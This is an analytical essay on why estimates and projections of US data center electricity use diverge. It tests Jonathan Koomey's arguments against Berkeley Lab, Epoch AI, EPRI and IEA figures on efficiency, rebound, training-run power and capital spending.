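Analysts disagree even on how much electricity US data centers used last year. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, estimated 256 TWh (Storrow, 2026, *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*), while the Energy Institute, a professional body, estimated nearly 313 TWh (McCarthy, 2026, *Data centers use more power in the US than in any other country*). Berkeley Lab's growth rate implies about 234 TWh, though that figure is partly a projection because the lab's main shipment data ended in September.

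Cryptocurrency mining may explain part of the gap, since S&P includes it and Berkeley Lab doesn't. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) lists S&P as a partner, so its total may also include mining, but the partnership alone doesn't establish that.

Analysts who start from capacity must also assume how much of it data centers use. Data centers running all year at S&P's 64.4 GW would use 564 TWh. The Energy Institute's total is 55% of that, and the International Data Center Authority's is 45%. Both percentages are plausible, so two analysts could agree on capacity and still differ by more than 50 TWh. Global estimates differ even more, with the Energy Institute reporting 788 TWh and the IEA 485 TWh.

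These differences grow when analysts project future use. If one forecaster starts from 234 TWh and another from 313, and both assume 20% growth a year, their figures for 2030 will be almost 200 TWh apart, about as much as all US data centers used in 2024.

### What Berkeley Lab's projection for 2030 leaves out

Smith and colleagues do not model technological breakthroughs, changes in the market, supply-chain problems, new regulation or shortages of grid power. They say putting numbers on these would require speculation. Their range of 521 to 843 TWh is an estimate of how much electricity data centers would use if companies bought and ran roughly the equipment that market analysts expect. It does not test Koomey's reasons for expecting slower growth, which are mostly of the kind they leave out.

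Even the low end, 9.5% of US electricity, is above the 8% in Koomey's bounding case, which he presented as near the upper limit. This counts against him, though it only compares one projection with another. The low end assumes that companies install 85% of the accelerators in the forecast. If investors lost confidence and companies bought half as many, electricity use would fall below the low end.

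The shipment forecasts are uncertain, and Smith and colleagues warn that they are especially so beyond the six months to two years for which customers have placed orders. That period is close to the limit Koomey sets for useful forecasts. Between successive editions, one data supplier cut its estimate of accelerator shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised its revenue estimate, because each chip was becoming more powerful and expensive. The lab also lacks data on exports, so it assumes that all the custom AI chips in the forecast go to US data centers, although Google runs some of its chips abroad.

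The percentages also depend on a forecast of total US electricity use. The 11.8% figure uses one from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the grid's reliability. That forecast implies that uses other than data centers will grow 24% from 2024 to 2030, a sharp break from nearly two decades of little growth. If they grew half as much, data centers' 649 TWh would be a larger share of the total, about 13%.

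Grid connections may be the tightest limit. Berkeley Lab's projection requires an average of 17.4 GW of new connection capacity a year, but BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of data-center demand in one year. At 10 GW a year, connections would fall about 44 GW short by 2030. Data centers can generate their own power, but the IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation for them by then, mostly in the United States. They could also make fuller use of their existing connections. Still, the projection looks difficult to reach without faster connections.

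Financing and public opposition could slow construction too. The IEA reports that the largest data-center companies plan to spend $715 billion in 2026, almost all the cash their businesses generate, and are borrowing more as a result. New York has adopted the first statewide moratorium on data-center development, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*. BloombergNEF analysts told the outlet that opposition had not yet been a major factor; 20 data centers had been canceled in 2026, and many more were going ahead.

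Leaving out breakthroughs can also make a forecast too low, as it did in a 2016 Berkeley Lab report that Koomey co-wrote. The report estimated that US data centers had used 70 TWh in 2014 and projected about 73 TWh for 2020, an increase of 4%. The lab later estimated that they had already used 76 TWh in 2018. It also estimated that data centers used about 2% of US electricity in 2020, which suggests roughly 80 to 95 TWh, or 10% to 30% more than the forecast.

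The error in the growth rate was larger. The lab later lowered its figure for 2014 to 58 TWh, so use had risen by at least a third by 2020. The 2016 forecast missed by less than that only because its starting figure was too high. It extended trends from a period when efficiency kept pace with demand, just before companies began installing AI servers in large numbers.

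## What his argument implies for projections of AI computing power

Data centers could use less electricity than forecasters expect either because companies do less computing than expected or because the computing takes less energy. Companies might do less computing if customers want less of it or if nobody can supply the money, chips or power for more. Only a shortfall in computing would slow compute scaling, which means improving AI by using more computation to train and run models. Koomey's doubts about electricity therefore don't by themselves imply that AI computing will grow slowly.

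Koomey's Ohio slides list both kinds of reasons. State restrictions or poor returns for investors would slow the growth of computing, while better chips and less precise arithmetic would reduce the energy needed for each computation. Moving AI tasks onto users' own devices, with chips such as Apple's neural engine, would cut data centers' electricity use without reducing computing. Smaller models are harder to classify because a small model that does a large one's work saves both computing and electricity, so growth in computing would slow, though progress in AI might not.

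### From growth in computing to growth in power

In Koomey's identity, electricity use equals computing divided by efficiency, and the same division applies to their yearly growth factors. Since 2000, the efficiency of computers at peak output has doubled about every 2.6 years, which is a factor of about 1.3 a year. If computing tripled each year and efficiency kept improving at that rate, electricity use would grow by a factor of 3 ÷ 1.3, or about 2.3, each year.

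The research group Epoch AI regularly updates its estimates of current AI growth rates in *Trends in AI* (2026). It estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, and that the computing companies use to train the leading language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware efficiency is improving by roughly 40% a year.

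Data on individual sites support the 40% figure. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled about every ten months. Computing per watt at the largest sites has therefore grown about 40% a year.

| Growth per year | Computing | Efficiency | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 3 times | 1.3 times | 2.3 times |
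| AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| Largest single AI data center | 3.3 times | 1.4 times | 2.3 times |
| Training of leading language models | 5 times | 1.4 times | 3.6 times |

The electricity figure for training is the energy used over a whole run. Power grows more slowly than this energy use because runs are also getting longer.

We can use these rates to roughly test Koomey's guess that US data centers would double their electricity use once more and then level off. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that the world's data centers will double their use by 2030 and that AI-focused ones will triple theirs. If the US doubling took five years and AI-focused data centers there also tripled their use, electricity for AI would grow about 25% a year. With efficiency gains of 40% a year, each kilowatt-hour would provide 5.4 times as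 much computing after five years, so AI computing would grow about 16-fold.

That is a lot of growth, but AI computing would grow almost 100-fold if it kept growing 2.5 times a year. Efficiency would have to double every year for computing to keep up that pace with the amount of electricity Koomey guesses it will use. Once electricity use leveled off, computing could grow only as fast as efficiency. So if efficiency keeps improving at its current rate, his guess implies that growth in computing will slow markedly, even though his general argument doesn't.

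### Power for the largest training runs

The power that companies need to train a single leading model is growing especially fast. In EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper written with Epoch AI, the researchers estimate that the largest training runs drew 100 to 150 megawatts in 2025. They project 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030, with 16 GW at the top of the range. They work from this formula:

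*growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in length of runs × growth in efficiency)*

With rates close to the historical ones, this gives growth by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, a year. The power companies actually used for the largest runs grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year from 2018 to 2025.

For the projection, the researchers assume training compute will keep growing about 4.2-fold a year. They expect efficiency to improve by 33% to 52% a year. The lower figure is the average of two historical trends, one for a broad set of graphics chips and a faster one for leading AI chips. The higher figure includes a further doubling of efficiency over five years from training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

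They also expect training runs to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year, compared with 26% to 50% in the past. Many runs already last about 100 days, and a company that trained a model for more than about 15 months would fall behind a rival that started later with better chips and algorithms. The researchers drew many random combinations of these rates and found that power would probably grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year.

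The assumption about the length of training runs is the weakest part of the method. If companies can't make runs much longer, they may settle for less computing instead of building larger clusters of chips, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers leave out limits on how much power utilities can deliver, and they expect fourfold annual growth in training compute to end by the 2030s. The 4 GW figure is better supported than the 16 GW one, because extending the historical trend in power also gives about 4 GW.

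So far the projection looks plausible. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the largest AI data centers were approaching a gigawatt. A company may not devote a whole site to one training run, but it can spread a run over several sites, as Google did with its Gemini models.

Koomey could still be right about national demand even if runs of this size take place. A cluster drawing 4 GW all year would use 35 TWh, about 5% of the 649 TWh that Smith and colleagues project for US data centers in 2030. The total depends much more on how many such clusters companies build and how many people use the models afterward.

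The white paper also has the kind of uncertain baseline that Koomey complains about. EPRI and Epoch AI projected more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide by 2030, starting from an assumed 10 GW in 2025. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity had reached about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. Capacity grew during the year, but probably not enough to explain the threefold difference.

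### How much efficiency could improve

Koomey thinks engineers can still make computing vastly more efficient. He and his colleagues cite Charles Leiserson and co-authors, who showed that better software and use of hardware could make one matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, 60,000 times faster. But Leiserson's group started from a simple program in Python, a slow language, whereas AI companies already run carefully tuned code on chips designed for this operation. EPRI reports that training runs typically achieve 30% to 40% of their chips' maximum output, so perfect tuning would get about three times as much from the same chips. Better algorithms could bring further savings by reducing the number of operations.

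Koomey's main example of such a gain is an efficient new model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek released it while his group was publishing its 2025 study, and the group added a note that such innovations could substantially reduce AI's future electricity needs. According to EPRI, the model matched or beat a leading Meta model with about a tenth of the training compute, drawing only about 3 megawatts.

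DeepSeek's saving was large but less unusual than it seemed. EPRI cites an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year over the past decade, so a tenfold gain is about two years of progress at that rate. Total training compute still grew rapidly over that decade. After DeepSeek's release, all the large US cloud companies announced substantial increases in AI investment.

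Koomey also expects much from special-purpose chips, which do one task very well. Today's AI accelerators are already fairly specialized, and their efficiency has been improving steadily. Nvidia's B200 does about 62% more computing per watt than the H100, which came out two years earlier. Google's sixth-generation AI chip is 67% more efficient than one it released a year before. Nvidia claims a 25-fold improvement for some tasks that involve answering users' requests, so the gains may be larger there than in training.

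Koomey's newest data show why engineers need these other methods. He and his colleague Zachary Schmidt began compiling a history of processors about five years ago and later worked with researchers at MIT, who released the database in November 2026. It covers general-purpose processors and GPUs, as Koomey (2026) recounts in *MIT processor database just released*. A graph he published in October shows that the number of transistors on general-purpose processors has fallen behind Moore's law, under which it doubles every two years.

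This slowdown weakens the case for low electricity use, because shrinking transistors used to provide much of the improvement in efficiency. Koomey thinks other methods can replace transistor shrinking, though he says they will require changes in technology, organization and business models. But the graph doesn't measure AI chips' efficiency. The 40% annual gain that Epoch AI reports for AI hardware doubles efficiency about every two years, faster than the post-2000 rate for computers in general.

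Koomey expects companies to work harder on efficiency as power becomes scarce. He told Latitude Media about a group at Berkeley Lab that wanted to build a 40-megawatt supercomputer. The lab's director, Steven Chu, said there wasn't enough power, so the group redesigned it to use 16 or 18 megawatts, and the lab still got its supercomputer. If AI companies respond the same way, a shortage of electricity will reduce AI computing by less than it would if efficiency stayed the same.

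### The dispute over rebound

Efficiency gains won't reduce electricity use if companies use them all to do more computing. After DeepSeek's release, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, invoked the Jevons paradox to argue that electricity demand would keep growing. Koomey replied in the Latitude Media interview that rebound effects are usually only 10% to 20%. For example, people with more efficient cars drive a little more but still keep most of the fuel savings. In an autumn 2026 blog post, he called the paradox "fallacious".

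The range for cars doesn't apply well to AI. Koomey argues that energy is only one of the costs of computing, so saving energy makes computing only slightly cheaper. Suppose electricity is a fifth of the cost of AI. If chips need 1% less energy and nothing else changes, AI becomes 0.2% cheaper. Use would have to grow 5% for every 1% fall in price to cancel the energy saving. Demand is rarely that sensitive to price, so on this narrow definition Koomey is probably right.

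But new AI chips also do more computing per dollar, an improvement that Epoch AI estimates at 49% a year since 2023, slightly faster than energy efficiency. If all the costs of AI fell as fast as the energy it needs per computation, AI use would have to grow only slightly more than 1% for every 1% fall in price for electricity use to rise. Koomey's group attributes such growth to technological change rather than energy efficiency, which is a fair distinction, but utilities have to supply the electricity either way.

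The recent growth in AI's electricity use also looks nothing like a rebound of 10% to 20%. The IEA reports that energy per task falls tenfold each year. At that rate, electricity use would have fallen by 72% if people had kept doing the same kinds of tasks and extra use had offset 20% of the saving. At AI-focused data centers, it rose by 50% in 2025. Much of that growth was probably not rebound, because many new users would have come anyway and AI agents do work that earlier systems couldn't. Still, applying the range for cars to AI's total electricity use would have produced a badly wrong forecast.

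Koomey and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers have so far put all their efficiency gains into better performance. But ordinary data centers used hardly any more electricity in the 2010s even though their services grew rapidly, so cheaper computing doesn't always lead to higher consumption. AI's electricity use depends on how much more AI people want as it gets cheaper. Koomey's underlying objection to Nadella is that AI companies treat this demand as infinite.

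### Whether scaling will keep paying

Koomey said in Ohio that conventional electricity forecasts assume AI will keep improving as companies build bigger models and train them on more data. He doubts that this will continue. He told Latitude Media that a tenfold increase in computing had typically raised accuracy by 10% to 30%, and that each further tenfold increase is much harder to build now that the industry is large. He adds in his slides that AI companies have already used most of the good data.

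The evidence on training data is mostly against him. EPRI cites research that found enough text for several more years of scaling, and companies can also train on images and video. Progress has also sped up since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

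A serious shortage of useful data should have slowed that progress, but the index doesn't show how much of the gain came from bigger training runs. According to EPRI, reasoning models benefit especially from using more computing when they answer, which could partly replace the growth in training. But they also need their own training, which works better with more computing. Either way, companies have a reason to keep adding computing.

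Koomey's point that AI companies charge less than their services cost may matter less as computing gets cheaper. The amount of computing that a dollar spent on chips buys is currently growing 49% a year, so it doubles in less than two years. A company that loses money on a service could eventually cover its costs without raising the price, if customers accepted the same quality. But many customers want newer models or agents that do far more computing, and Koomey's slides also list agents as a reason for rising costs.

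In early 2025, Koomey saw no obvious way for OpenAI to become profitable without a massive increase in demand and higher prices. Demand has grown since then. The IEA reports that more people are using AI and that energy-intensive uses are increasing. But if a company charges less for a service than it costs to provide, heavier use adds to its losses.

Epoch AI estimates that training costs are also rising 3.5-fold each year. The Memphis cluster where the company xAI trained its Grok 3 model cost about $7 billion, according to EPRI's white paper. If scaling continued at the same pace, a single cluster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. The researchers project steep growth, but they share Koomey's doubt about whether better models and higher revenue would justify such spending, which they consider a key uncertainty.

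Growth in AI computing power has already slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Money may become the tighter limit. Computing per dollar is improving 49% a year, so companies must increase chip spending by about 68% a year to keep adding 2.5 times as much computing as the year before. They are doing so for now. The IEA expects capital spending by five large technology companies to rise 75% in 2026. But in June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. Beyond that point, growth depends increasingly on lenders, shareholders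 and savings.

If those sources limited growth in chip spending to 30% a year, new computing would grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year instead of 2.5, and the power it needs would grow by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 1.8. Projections that extend today's trends would then be too high for both AI computing and electricity.
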